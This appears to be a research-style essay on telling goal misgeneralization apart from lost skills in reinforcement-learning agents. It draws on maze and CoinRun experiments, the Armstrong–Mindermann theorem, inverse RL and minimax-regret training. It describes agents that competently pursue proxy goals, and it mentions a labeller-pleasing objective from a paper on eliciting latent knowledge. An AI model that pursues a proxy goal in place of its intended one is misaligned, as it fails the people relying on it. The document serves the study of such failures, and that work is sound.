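Planning agents like these produce explicit targets that experimenters can inspect. In most networks, experimenters have to find out whether the agent represents the intended target and whether that representation affects its behaviour.

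To test whether a maze-solving mouse can see the cheese, experimenters could look inside its network for channels (grids of numbers) that track the cheese's position. They could then edit those channels to mark an empty square. If the mouse heads for that square, the network represents the cheese's position, and this representation helps steer the mouse. If the channels also mark the right square in mazes where the mouse runs past the cheese, failure to see the cheese is a poor explanation for those runs.

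Experimenters could look for plans in a similar way, by checking whether the network's internal activity predicts the agent's later moves and whether editing that activity changes them. If a failing agent had a good plan but moved badly, that would suggest a fault in execution, while a good plan to reach the wrong place would suggest a fault in the goal or in perception.

Finding a representation is not enough without the edit, because a network can contain information it does not use. Failing to find one is also weak evidence, since the search may have missed it. If the edit works only partly, other factors may also influence the agent's choice.

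Maps of which pixels matter are less informative. In *Pong*, such maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, which suggested sensible play. They did not show that the agent was using the opponent's paddle to locate the ball, which Delfosse and colleagues discovered only by other means. Langosco and colleagues' maps for *CoinRun* were meant to show whether each pixel raised or lowered the critic's estimate, but the direction of the effect was often hard to understand. For example, dangerous buzzsaws sometimes appeared to raise the estimate. The team therefore looked only at the size of each effect. They also scaled each map by its own largest value, so equally bright coins in two maps may not have affected the estimate equally.

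### A policy that can be read

A decision tree is much easier to inspect than a neural network, because it reaches each action through a series of yes-or-no questions. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) presents SYMPOL, a method that trains such a tree directly. A common alternative is to train a neural network and then build a tree that imitates it, but the copy may behave differently. In a spacecraft-landing task, a network had an average reward of 241 and the small tree built from it averaged −197, so you would learn little about the network by reading that tree.

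The SYMPOL agent learned to cross a small grid in which the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. Its decision tree checks the squares around the agent. In effect, the agent follows the wall by keeping an empty square on its left, and it doesn't step into lava. The tree has no rule for going around lava, so one can predict that the agent will fail when the goal or the lava moves, and in the tests it got stuck.

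The paper presents this as goal misgeneralization, but the tree suggests otherwise, because the agent did not go competently to another place and its rule does not refer to a destination. The agent resembles Orseau and colleagues' wall-following triangle, which their method classified as a device. When the agent was trained with the goal and lava in random positions, its new tree included rules for recognising the goal and walking into it, and the agent solved the changed levels.

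Reading the tree this way works because its questions are about named things, such as "lava" or "empty". *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) notes that tree-based models have serious limitations with images and text, so the method is hard to apply to an agent that plays from raw pixels.

### Grading a failure with several causes

When a failure has several causes, a single label hides most of them. It is more useful to grade the agent separately on its goal, its perception, its planning and its execution. The following numbers are invented. A mouse reaches cheese in unfamiliar places in 41% of mazes, and experimenters test each part of the task:

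| Part | Test | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Chooses cheese over the corner when it has registered both | 90% |
| Perception | Its internal channels mark the right square | 60% |
| Planning | Picks a route that leads to its chosen target | 80% |
| Execution | Follows the route to the end | 95% |

If the mouse needs all four and they fail independently, its overall success rate is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.95, or 41%. Perfect perception would raise this to 68%, while a perfect goal would raise it only to 46%. The mouse's goal is slightly wrong, but correcting it first would be a poor use of effort.

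Real faults often depend on each other. In the planning agents, for example, one bad distance estimate affects both which target the agent chooses and how it tries to get there. Experimenters can check for this by replacing one part with a perfect substitute, such as giving the mouse the true position of the cheese in a form it can use. If success rises to 50% instead of the expected 68%, the parts depend on each other or one of the tests was wrong.

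Blüml and colleagues' test of agents that receive descriptions of objects is a rough version of this experiment. Better perception protected the agents against changes of colour, but they still lost much of their score in most games where the gameplay changed, so perception was only part of the problem.

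## Can behaviour alone separate an agent's goal from its skill?

A mouse that goes to the corner in every maze may want the corner and be good at getting there, or it may want the cheese and have a fault that reliably sends it to the corner. Grading the mouse's goal separately from its perception and planning requires choosing between these explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of observed behaviour can show which explanation is right without further assumptions. They wrote about inferring what people want from what they do, which is hard because people make systematic mistakes, but the core of their proof applies to any policy.

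### One policy, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent by two parts. The reward function R gives a number to each action in each situation, and represents what the agent wants. The planner p turns a reward function into a policy, and contains all the agent's skills and biases. A planner and a reward function together explain an observed policy π if

p(R) = π

Suppose a mouse comes to a fork where left leads to the corner and right leads to the cheese, and it always goes left. At least four pairs explain this:

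| Explanation | Planner | Reward for left | Reward for right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the corner and is skilled | Takes the higher reward | 1 | 0 |
| Wants nothing in particular | Goes left whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 |
| Dislikes the corner and gets everything backwards | Takes the lower reward | −1 | 0 |
| Wants the cheese and cannot act on it | Goes left whatever the rewards | 0 | 1 |

The top three rows are small versions of what Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate pairs. One can build them for any policy, in any number of situations:

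- For a perfect planner, give a reward of 1 to whatever the agent does in each situation and 0 to every other action. A planner that always takes the highest immediate reward then reproduces the policy exactly. If the mouse walks into a wall, this explanation implies that it wanted to.
- For a planner that ignores rewards, set every reward to 0 and let the planner return the observed policy no matter what reward function it receives.
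- For a reversed pair, put a minus sign on every reward in the perfect planner's reward function, and let the planner take the lowest reward instead of the highest.

The bottom row illustrates a more general theorem, that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner that returns the observed policy for every reward function meets this condition. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward function as the agent's goal.

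This matters to anyone who acts on a guess about the agent's goal. Suppose rewards range from −1 to 1, and someone wants to carry the mouse to whichever place it prefers. If they choose the wrong place, the mouse could lose 2 units of reward. If they toss a coin, it loses at most 1 on average, and no other way of choosing guarantees a lower limit on the average loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general version of this result: whatever policy a helper follows, some reward function makes its loss at least half of the largest possible loss.

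### What new environments can settle

New mazes can separate one candidate goal from another, as the permeable wall did in *CoinRun*. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) explains when this works. In the paper, an observer tries to infer the reward function of an agent that the observer knows acts optimally.

Some of the observer's uncertainty is representational, meaning that different reward numbers can express the same goal. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four squares lead to the same behaviour in every environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so no experiment can tell them apart, and there is no need to. A reward that is the same everywhere also fits any behaviour, because the agent's actions don't affect the reward it gets.

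The rest of the ambiguity is experimental, meaning that two reward functions that really differ can make the same behaviour optimal in one environment. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent takes the shortest path to a square x. It may value only x, or it may also value a square y a little and pass through y when y lies on a shortest path to x. They show that changing the walls can reveal that the agent values y, and that it prefers y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11. If rewards lose 20% of their value with each step of delay, as in Amin and Singh's simulations, y must be worth at least 0.8⁷, or about a fifth, as much as x.

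An observer with complete control over the environment could find the value of every square. To find the best square, the observer sets up pairs of squares and lets the agent either stay on one or move to the other, which halves the number of candidates each time. The observer can find the worst square in the same way, then work out the value of every other square by letting the agent choose between staying there and taking a gamble between the best and worst squares. About 25 experiments would be enough to find every value on a 20 by 20 grid to within 1% of the range.

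An observer who can only build walls can learn less about the agent's goal. In Amin and Singh's simulations with 10 by 10 mazes, the most valuable square was worth 10, and the best estimate from a single maze was still off by more than 5 for at least one square.

Arghal and colleagues list the strong assumptions needed to identify a goal in this way. Everything relevant must be observable, the agent must act optimally for its goal and generalize perfectly to new environments, and the observer must be able to design those environments. But when an agent fails after its environment is changed, its ability to generalize is in doubt.

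### What they cannot settle

Armstrong and Mindermann drop the assumption that the agent acts optimally. Without it, testing the agent in more environments can't resolve the ambiguity between goal and skill. Their proof assumes the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation. A thousand mazes can be treated as one long list of situations, and the methods for constructing degenerate pairs of planner and reward work on a list of any length.

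Watching the mouse in new mazes tells us more about its policy, but leaves as many kinds of explanation for that policy as before. Suppose we explained the mouse's choice at the fork by a planner that ignores rewards and always goes left. If the corner is on the right in the next maze and the mouse goes right, that planner was wrong. But we can replace it with one that goes left in the first maze and right in the second, and still ignores rewards.

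Experiments with many mazes can therefore show where an agent goes, and that it isn't repeating a memorized route. Calling the destination its goal also requires an assumption about its planner. Orseau and colleagues make this assumption explicit in their comparison of agents and devices by considering only agents that usually take a best action.

### Why simplicity is not enough

Occam's razor is the rule of preferring the simpler of two explanations that fit the data equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this rule does not eliminate the degenerate pairs, even though these pairs look contrived. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity.

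The numbers in this example of their argument are invented. Suppose the simplest pair of planner and reward function that explains a policy takes 10,000 bits to write down. A program can contain that pair, run the planner on the reward function to get the policy, and then define a new planner that returns this policy whatever the rewards. If the extra instructions take 100 bits, the new planner takes at most 10,100 bits. It is therefore always among the simplest explanations, as are the other two degenerate pairs.

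Reversing both the planner and the rewards also takes only a few extra instructions. A skilled mouse that wants the corner is therefore about as simple to describe as a mouse that dislikes the corner but always chooses what it likes least.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a reasonable explanation of human behaviour is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. One of their reasons is that human biases are full of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A full account of human planning would have to specify how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

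This conjecture is less convincing for a maze agent. "Take the shortest path to the top right corner" may be the shortest description of the mouse's entire policy. The degenerate explanations would then have to contain that description, so they would be longer, but by no more than the 100 bits of extra instructions. The difference also depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds only for "reasonable" languages, and defining "reasonable" is an open problem.

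Critics have objected that the same argument would apply to physics. Replacing the laws of nature with "laws" that list everything that ever happens, whatever the initial conditions, would add little to the theory's length. Yet physicists do seem to discover laws. One answer is that simplicity may be enough to predict events without showing which part of the theory is a law and which part is an initial condition. Similarly, simplicity can help us predict where the mouse will go in the next maze, but it doesn't show which part of the prediction comes from the mouse's goal and which part comes from its skill.

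### A mouse that wants the cheese

The theorem allows any planner, including absurd ones. A more realistic version of the biased mouse wants the cheese but believes it is always in the top right corner. It plans well from this false belief, so it takes the shortest path to the corner.

Under this explanation, the mouse wants cheese, so it should start searching when it reaches the corner and finds none. If it stays in the corner, someone could defend the explanation by adding that the mouse's belief never changes, whatever it sees. If it then ignores cheese placed right beside it, they could add that it can't recognise cheese. The theorem guarantees that some such addition can always make the explanation fit the behaviour.

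Experiments can test for a particular fault, but they can't rule out every fault. Anyone who claims that the mouse wants the cheese should name the fault before the test, because an explanation that needs a new fault after every experiment doesn't predict anything. Likewise, anyone who claims that it wants the corner should say beforehand which corner.

The two explanations also suggest different fixes. A mouse with a false belief about cheese needs to learn where cheese can be. If the mouse instead wants the corner, it may already know where the cheese is, and teaching it this again would make no difference.

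### What other evidence adds

One reply to the theorem, from the discussion of Mikulik's *2-D Robustness*, is that it rules out only a naive reading of behaviour. In practice, researchers can also retrain an agent, prompt it differently or look at how it was built, and people can often tell incompetence from a different aim.

Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people make such judgements and often agree on them. They conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. The reply is therefore compatible with the theorem, but each kind of evidence relies on its own assumptions.

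Knowing how an agent was built can be enough to separate its goal from its skill. Some robots plan by searching for a movement that scores well on a reward function written by an engineer. The reward function is the goal and the search is the skill, and they are separate pieces of code. In an unfamiliar setting, the search may be too weak to find a good movement. An observer who assumed perfect planning would then infer the wrong reward function from the robot's behaviour.

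A trained neural network doesn't come with its parts labelled, but knowing its design still rules out some planners. For example, an agent without memory can't be acting on something it saw ten moves ago and can no longer see. An agent's training history is less decisive. If the cheese was always in the corner during training, a mouse that wanted the corner would have earned full reward, and so would a mouse that wanted the cheese but had a false belief about it.

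Retraining, used earlier as a test of skill, is also ambiguous here. Suppose the failing mouse learns to find cheese anywhere after very little training. It may have kept its planner and changed its goal from the corner to the cheese, or it may have wanted the cheese all along and lost a false belief about where to find it. Fast recovery suggests that little needed to change, but we can't conclude that the goal changed unless we assume that goals are easier to retrain than beliefs or have another way to tell the two apart. Prompting raises a similar problem, because a reworded instruction may change what a language model tries to do or give it a hint it needed.

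Looking inside the network can separate the two explanations more directly. If the channels that track cheese mark the corner even when the cheese is elsewhere, that is evidence that the mouse falsely believes the cheese is in the corner. But calling those channels a belief rather than part of a goal is still an interpretation, even if editing them changes where the mouse goes.

These assumptions are all reasonable, but they have to come from something other than the record of where the mouse went. Several independent kinds of evidence can support the same diagnosis.

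### Predicting a competent agent

Even if we knew that an agent was competent, we could only partly predict from its past behaviour what it would do next. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how much an observer can predict. They assume that the agent has an internal model of the world that is accurate about the effects of its decisions in training, and that the agent always picks the decision with the highest expected utility under that model. The observer sees what happens in training, including the utility.

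The paper's main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. There are five equally common types of patient. In training, a blood pressure indicator is 1 for two of the types and 0 for the other three. After training, the AI will treat patients who also take a second drug, which sets the indicator to 1 for everyone.

When the indicator is 1, B works for both types observed in training and A works for only one, so B leads by 0.2 in overall success rate. Nobody has seen how the other three types respond when their indicator is 1. In the AI's internal model, all three might recover only with B or only with A, which could raise or lower B's lead by up to 0.6. The AI's estimate of B's lead can therefore be anything from −0.4 to 0.8, and the observer can't tell which treatment the AI will choose.

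Bellot and colleagues give two internal models that both fit the training data perfectly. In the first, treatment A would work for 20% of patients in the new situation and B for 80%, so an AI with this model would choose B. In the second, A would work for 80% and B for 40%, so an AI with this model would choose A.

The paper's first theorem states exactly when an observer can rule out a decision. In a case as simple as this one, that is possible only if the new circumstance already applied to more than half of the training cases. Here it applied to 40%, so the observer can't rule out any decision. Observing the AI in more environments or knowing more about what causes what can narrow the range of possible decisions. If the observer knows only that something about the blood pressure has changed, but not how, they can't rule out any decision, whatever the training data.

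These calculations assume that the AI's utility is known, but in a suspected case of goal misgeneralization, the utility is in question. Bellot and colleagues also consider an AI that pursues a proxy. If the proxy indicates success in at least 90% of the cases where the intended measure does, B's lead could be anything from −0.64 to 0.82. If nobody knows how the two measures are related, it could be anything from −1 to 1, so the observer can predict nothing.

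They can also allow for an agent that doesn't notice small differences between options, by ruling out a decision only when another is better by some margin. This covers minor imperfections, but not the systematic biases that make Armstrong and Mindermann's problem hard.

### Building competence into the definition

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training AI systems to report their beliefs honestly, makes competence part of the definition of goal misgeneralization. Under its definitions, an agent is robustly capable if its policy is optimal under every change to its environment. An agent misgeneralizes its goal if it is robustly capable at the training objective in the training environments, but in new environments is robustly capable at some other objective and does very badly at the intended one.

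They prove that training can produce such an agent whenever two conditions hold. The two objectives must have the same optimal policies throughout training but lead to very different results elsewhere, and the training method must not favour one robustly capable agent over another. For instance, a system might learn from an engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. If all the labels are right, "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say" earn the same reward. The two objectives require different answers when the code contains a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice.

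The definition is clear but hard to apply to real agents. A mouse that reaches the corner in 90 mazes out of 100 isn't optimal at reaching the corner, so strictly it doesn't qualify. The definition may also be too easy to satisfy. As stated, it doesn't restrict the other objective, so even a stumbling mouse could count as optimal at doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues' rule that utility may depend on states but not on actions would exclude that objective.

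### Does the agent have a separate goal?

All these methods are meant to identify a single goal, but some critics of the term "goal misgeneralization" doubt that an agent always has one. The agent may have learned a slightly wrong version of the intended goal, or it may have several drives that happened to produce the right behaviour together in training but no longer do when the environment changes.

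The critics compare this with evolution. Natural selection favoured primates that left more descendants, but the primates had no concept of reproductive fitness and weren't trying to maximize it. They had other drives, which no longer led to more descendants once humans invented contraception. Humans who used it were still acting on those drives, not misapplying a concept of fitness.

Mini and colleagues' maze agent, which goes to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others, could be an example of such a mixture. One can always describe two drives as one goal with two parts, so the difference may be only a matter of degree, but it can still affect the remedy. Correcting how the agent represents cheese would not help much if it also seeks the corner.

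*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) gives another reason for caution, which is that we have no list of likely goals for language models like the one we have for animals. Feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are usually reasonable guesses about what an animal wants, so an observer can use a dog's beliefs about unattended food to predict what it will do. "Reduce training loss" is an obvious candidate for a language model's goal, but the paper compares this to saying that every animal's goal is to maximize its genetic fitness, which animals don't think about. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the list of animal drives is a well-supported normative assumption.

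Defenders of the term reply, in line with Shah and colleagues' definition, that a goal is a description that predicts behaviour well. If two explanations predict the same actions in every environment, no further fact determines which is right. On this view, there is no difference between the reversed mouse and the mouse that wants the corner, and we may as well use the description that is easier to work with.

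That answer is good enough if we only want to know where the mouse will go. It is less satisfactory if we want to repair the mouse, because two networks with the same policy can respond differently to the same retraining. One might start looking for cheese after a few thousand steps, while the other keeps returning to the corner. A description of the mouse's goal can distinguish these cases only if it also predicts how retraining will change the mouse, which we cannot learn from its current behaviour.

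## What happens to the next round of training when a failure is misread?

Behaviour alone cannot prove which goal the mouse has learned, but its designers still have to decide what to change before they train it again. A common method is domain randomization, which trains the agent on levels where certain features, called randomized factors, vary at random so that it cannot rely on them. Designers cannot vary everything, and Shah and colleagues point out that it is hard even to anticipate which kinds of variety will matter, but a diagnosis of the failure narrows the choice.

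### Choosing what to vary

If an agent has the wrong goal, it needs training in which the proxy no longer coincides with the intended goal. An agent that has lost a skill needs training that varies whatever made the skill fail, such as the game's appearance, physics, level layout or difficulty.

| Failure | Diagnosis | What to vary next |
|---|---|---|
| *CoinRun* agent runs past the moved coin | Wrong goal | Position of the coin |
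| Agent keeps collecting shields after the monsters are gone | Wrong goal | Length of the episodes |
| Sphere-visiting agent follows the anti-expert | Wrong goal | Reliability of the partner |
| Sphere-visiting agent gets stuck when its view is flipped | Lost skill | Orientation of the view |
| *Breakout* agent collapses when the paddle and ball turn red | Lost skill | Colours |

Experiments support the remedies in the first two rows. Agents trained with varied coin positions went for the coin when it was moved, and agents trained on longer episodes in Monster Gridworld did not hoard shields. The team that built the sphere-visiting agent suggested the third remedy, and Shah and colleagues report it without testing it. The last two remedies are inferences from the diagnosis.

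The kind of factor does not always match the kind of failure. In Monster Gridworld, episode length separated "collect shields" from "collect shields while there are monsters", even though it looks like a matter of difficulty. Moving a coin separates two goals, but it can also require a jump that the agent has never practised. The effect of new levels depends on whether they reward the two candidate goals differently, exercise the weak skill, or do both.

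### Reading a wrong goal as a lost skill

Suppose the designers of a *CoinRun* agent see that it scores poorly when the coin is moved and conclude that it needs more practice. Cobbe and colleagues had found that agents trained on more levels did better on new ones, so the designers generate more levels, with more monsters and wider gaps, but leave the coin at the right-hand end of each. Running right still earns as much reward as going for the coin, so the reward does not push the agent toward a different goal.

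This kind of variety helped little in the published experiments. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels and Shah and colleagues trained theirs on about 100 million, but both groups' agents still ran past coins that had been moved. Langosco and colleagues conclude that agents need "diversity of a different sort".

Extra practice could even make things worse. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, make this argument about an agent that plans with two learned models:

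- The transition model, p(s_t | s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}), predicts the next situation from the current one and the agent's action.
- The reward model, p(r_t | s_t), predicts how much reward a situation brings.

The agent generates many plans, uses the transition model to predict where each one leads, and carries out the plan that the reward model rates highest. A better transition model makes the plans more likely to work, which should reduce capability failures. But if the reward model is systematically biased, the agent will plan more competently towards the wrong goal. Ngo and colleagues conclude that methods which usually improve generalization may be useless or harmful here.

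As an example with invented numbers, suppose a mouse's reward model overrates the top right corner. With a poor transition model, the mouse reaches the corner in 50 mazes out of 100 and reaches the cheese by accident in 20 others. With a better transition model, it reaches the corner in 95 mazes and the cheese in only 5, so its score falls even though its navigation has improved.

Ngo and colleagues argue for this effect but do not measure it. They offer the planning agent mainly as a guide to intuition, and many agents, including the *CoinRun* ones, have no separate transition and reward models. Neither *CoinRun* team retrained a failing agent on harder levels to see whether it became worse. The closest measured case is probably the tree-chopping agent, whose reward collapsed after it chopped well enough to destroy the forest. Greater skill did reduce its reward, although nobody had misdiagnosed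 it.

This mistake can also look like progress, because the agent's skills are improving and its score rises on ordinary levels, including new ones. Designers will discover that the problem remains only if they move the coin again.

### Reading a lost skill as a wrong goal

The opposite mistake wastes training on a proxy that the agent was not following. If the sphere-visiting agent got stuck when its view was flipped, designers who knew that it tended to follow its partners might blame that habit and train it with a mix of reliable and unreliable partners. The agent might become more selective about which partners it followed, but it would still have had no practice with a flipped view and would probably get stuck again.

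The new training could also weaken a useful habit. Following an expert is a quick way to find the right order of the spheres, so if every partner in deployment is an expert, learning to distrust partners would only slow the agent down.

A good result after retraining doesn't prove the diagnosis was right. Suppose a mouse wants the cheese but can find its way only in the top right part of the maze. Its designers think it wants to reach the top right corner, so they retrain it with the cheese in random places. The mouse now has to cross every part of the maze, so it gets better at navigating and starts to find the cheese. The change happened to train the weak skill, but the designers may still believe they corrected a goal.

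The consequences described here are predictions. The studies that varied coins and cheese started with agents that had kept their skills, so they did not test how misreading a failure affects the next round of training.

### How far and how often the target has to move

When a failure is correctly diagnosed as a wrong goal, a small change to training can be enough. Langosco and colleagues trained *CoinRun* agents with the coin placed at random in different shares of the training levels. A share of just 2% greatly reduced how often agents reached the end of a level without collecting the coin, and larger shares reduced it further.

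Shah and colleagues changed every level slightly instead of changing a few levels completely. They placed the coin at a random horizontal position within the last 20% of each training level. The resulting agents collected coins placed anywhere in the level, although they had never trained with a coin in the first 80%.

A similar change was much less effective in the maze. Langosco and colleagues' agents kept using location as a proxy until the cheese could appear in quite a large region. The team found this somewhat surprising, since the corner no longer perfectly predicted where the cheese was.

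One possible explanation is that the proxy remained more useful in the maze. A mouse that goes to the top right corner and then looks for cheese nearby loses very little time if the cheese is always a few squares away, whereas a *CoinRun* agent that runs under a coin on a ledge has to turn back to get it. This explanation is untested, and the two games differ in many other ways.

"We randomized the position" doesn't describe a remedy well enough, because it leaves out how many levels had a moved target, how far the target moved, and how much reward an agent lost by continuing to follow the proxy.

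### Training on the levels with the most regret

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* studies the effect of these choices more systematically. The paper defines a level as non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal. A level is C-distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy scores more than C below the best possible score on the intended goal.

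Ordinary training optimizes the average score over the training levels. The paper's first theorem shows why this can leave a wrong goal in place. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and 1% of the training levels are distinguishing. A policy that follows the proxy everywhere can be perfect on the other 99%, so it loses at most 0.01 on average. If training stops at any policy within 0.02 of the best average, it may stop at this one. If every level in deployment is distinguishing with C = 0.5, the same policy can then lose more than 0.5 on average. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible, but not how likely training is to produce it.

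The proposed alternative uses regret, which is the gap between the best possible score on a level and the agent's own score:

G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Here θ is a level, π is the agent's policy, and V is the average score of a policy on that level. Minimax regret training looks for the policy that minimizes the highest average regret an opponent can cause by choosing the mixture of levels. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the opponent can choose levels with the cheese far from the corner until ignoring it is no longer a good strategy.

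The second theorem guarantees that a policy within ε of the smallest worst-case regret will score within ε of the best possible average in deployment. This holds for every shift, as long as the opponent can choose the levels that occur in deployment and the agent can observe everything relevant about them. The guarantee is weaker if the opponent is imperfect or the agent sees only part of the level.

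#### The methods and environments

The experiments compare domain randomization with two methods that approximate minimax regret. All three use the same kind of network and update it with the same amount of experience.

- Domain randomization draws new levels from a fixed mixture throughout training.
- Robust prioritized level replay (PLR⊥) draws levels from the same mixture, estimates the agent's regret on each, and keeps those with the highest regret in a store of 4,096 levels. The agent learns only from levels in the store.
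- ACCEL does the same, but also makes small random edits to stored levels, such as adding a wall, and keeps the results if they have high regret.

Estimating regret requires knowing the best possible score. One version of each method calculates this score exactly with a shortest-path algorithm. The other uses the highest score the agent has achieved on that level, which would also be available in environments nobody can solve exactly.

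The three environments are 13-by-13 grids. In the first, the cheese is usually in the top left corner. The second is the rebuilt version of Keys and Chests. In the third, the cheese usually lies on a dish, and the proxy is to go to the dish. The mouse receives each image as a stack of grids, and the dish is easier to learn because its position appears in six of them, while the cheese's appears in only one. The share of distinguishing levels in the training mixture ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with further runs at zero and 100%.

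#### What the experiments found

In the corner maze and in Keys and Chests, domain randomization produced agents with the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. In the dish maze, about 1% was enough. In the corner maze, every regret-based method succeeded at 1%, and some succeeded with less. The strongest combination, ACCEL with the exact best score, worked well in all three environments at every share of distinguishing levels above zero, down to 1 in 100,000.

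These percentages depend on how many grids show the dish's position, so they are not general safety thresholds. Even domain randomization was fairly robust at small shares when only one grid showed the dish's position, as with the cheese. Extra copies of the dish's position made domain randomization much more likely to produce the wrong goal, while the regret-based methods did about as well as before. The paper also describes Langosco and colleagues' 2% result in *CoinRun* as preventing goal misgeneralization, but Langosco and colleagues claim only a great improvement.

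Longer training helped only a little. In the dish maze with 0.1% distinguishing levels, domain randomization gradually overcame the wrong goal as training continued past the usual 200 million steps. With smaller shares, even 1.5 billion steps of domain randomization did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million. At a share of 1 in 10,000, 1.5 billion steps include only about 150,000 on distinguishing levels, if episodes are equally long. A share of 10% would give 20 million such steps in the usual training time.

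The regret-based methods had failures too. In Keys and Chests, ACCEL did worse than domain randomization when it had to estimate the best possible score from the agent's own results. An agent rarely gets a high score by chance on levels with only three chests, so ACCEL underestimated how much better the agent could have done on them. ACCEL's edits then seem to have made the problem worse by producing more of the levels it wrongly rated as useful.

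The methods also depend on what the designers allow to vary. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could change the walls or the mouse's starting square, but never moved the cheese. If the training mixture had no levels that distinguished the right goal from the wrong one, ACCEL therefore had none to find or copy. When the edits could move the cheese, ACCEL could prevent the wrong goal even without such levels in the mixture. Designers who mistake a wrong goal for poor navigation might allow only the walls to change, and the method would then search only levels that cannot correct the goal.

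The paper assumes that the reward is reliable when the target moves. If designers specified the reward badly for unusual situations, training harder on those situations could teach the agent the wrong thing. If no available level separates the proxy from the intended goal, the agent can't learn which to pursue from either domain randomization or a regret score.

### Does a regret score show which failure it is?

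On a single level, regret (the gap between the best possible score and the agent's score) does not distinguish a wrong goal from a lost skill. Suppose the cheese is 20 steps away and the reward shrinks by 0.1% with each step, as in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. A mouse that takes the shortest path to the cheese scores 0.999¹⁹, or about 0.98. A mouse that goes straight to the corner and a mouse that gets stuck behind a wall both score 0, so both have a regret of about 0.98.

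Regret does distinguish either failure from an impossible level. If walls block every route to the cheese, the best possible score is 0, so the mouse's regret is 0 too. The paper also tested opponents that chose the levels with the lowest score instead of the highest regret. In the corner maze, for most training mixtures, about 80% of the levels these opponents stored were impossible, compared with about 18% of the ordinary levels with cheese in the corner. The agents did badly even on ordinary levels, probably because they almost never received a reward. Designers who simply add more of whatever levels an agent fails could also fill its training with impossible ones.

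Comparing regret across different kinds of level is more informative, especially if experimenters also record where the mouse goes:

| Mouse | Regret, cheese in the corner | Regret, cheese elsewhere | Reaches the corner when the cheese is elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads for the corner | Low | High | Usually |
| Navigates badly everywhere | High | High | Rarely |
| Seeks the cheese but gets lost away from familiar routes | Low | High | Rarely |

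The regret scores separate the second mouse from the other two, but not the first from the third. Experimenters need to know how well each mouse does on the proxy to tell those two apart, and the paper measures this too. Someone must already have identified the proxy before experimenters can sort the levels or score the mice on it.

Estimated regret can hide a failure completely. If the mouse has gone to the corner every time it played a level, its highest and current scores there are both 0, so its estimated regret is also 0, just as it would be if the cheese were out of reach. Reaching the cheese once by accident would raise the estimate to nearly 1. The hardest agents to catch this way are therefore those that never succeed, whether because they always follow their proxy or because they lack a skill.

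Training methods that favor high-regret levels don't have to distinguish a wrong goal from a lost skill, which can be an advantage. Earlier researchers promoted these methods for improving skills, but they also worked against wrong goals. They offer some protection against a misdiagnosis if the levels they can choose from include the right kind of change.

### What is one more control worth?

Training on the wrong levels usually takes much more computing time than a control that only runs the existing agent on new levels. Each of Langosco and colleagues' training runs took about 30 hours on a graphics processor (GPU), so ten runs would take about 300 GPU-hours.

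The remaining numbers are invented. After a first test, a team thinks there is a 60% chance that its agent has the wrong goal and a 40% chance that it has lost a skill. Treating a lost skill as a wrong goal would waste one round of training, or 300 GPU-hours. The opposite mistake would waste 400, because the team would also have to generate and test harder levels. A further control would take 10 GPU-hours and identify the failure correctly 90% of the time, whichever failure it is. The team could also train on both kinds of variation at once, which would take an extra 60 GPU-hours.

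| Decision | Extra cost if the goal is wrong | Extra cost if a skill is lost | Average extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat it as a wrong goal | 0 | 300 | 120 |
| Treat it as a lost skill | 400 | 0 | 240 |
| Vary both factors | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Run the control and follow its result | 50 | 40 | 46 |

Running the control uses the least compute on average, even though it sometimes gives the wrong diagnosis. If the goal is wrong, for example, the team spends 10 GPU-hours on the control and has a 10% chance of wasting another 400, for an average of 50. Compared with acting on the first diagnosis, the control saves 74 GPU-hours on average. Varying both factors is nearly as good, but if the agent then improves, the team will not know which change helped.

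A control is worth running only if some result would change what the team does next. If the team had been 95% sure of a wrong goal, treating the failure as one would have wasted only 15 GPU-hours on average, and no control result would have justified a different choice. Even if the control had pointed to a lost skill, a wrong goal would still have been about twice as likely.

The size of the loss from an error can matter more than the error's probability. Suppose the team is 90% sure that a skill is lost, but a more capable agent with the wrong goal would cause damage equivalent to 2,000 GPU-hours. Treating the failure as a lost skill loses an average of 200 GPU-hours, and treating it as a wrong goal loses 270. Running the control reduces the average loss to 57 GPU-hours, including those the control uses. If Ngo and colleagues are right that improving the wrong agent can do harm, their argument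 would affect a budget in this way.

### Mixed and undecided cases

If the controls show both a wrong goal and a lost skill, as with the mouse that headed for the corner and also navigated badly in a disturbed view, the next round of training should vary both factors independently. If the view is disturbed only when the cheese has moved, the mouse could learn "go to the corner unless the view is disturbed", and would go back to the corner once the view was clear. Training therefore needs clear and disturbed views both with the cheese in the corner and with the cheese elsewhere.

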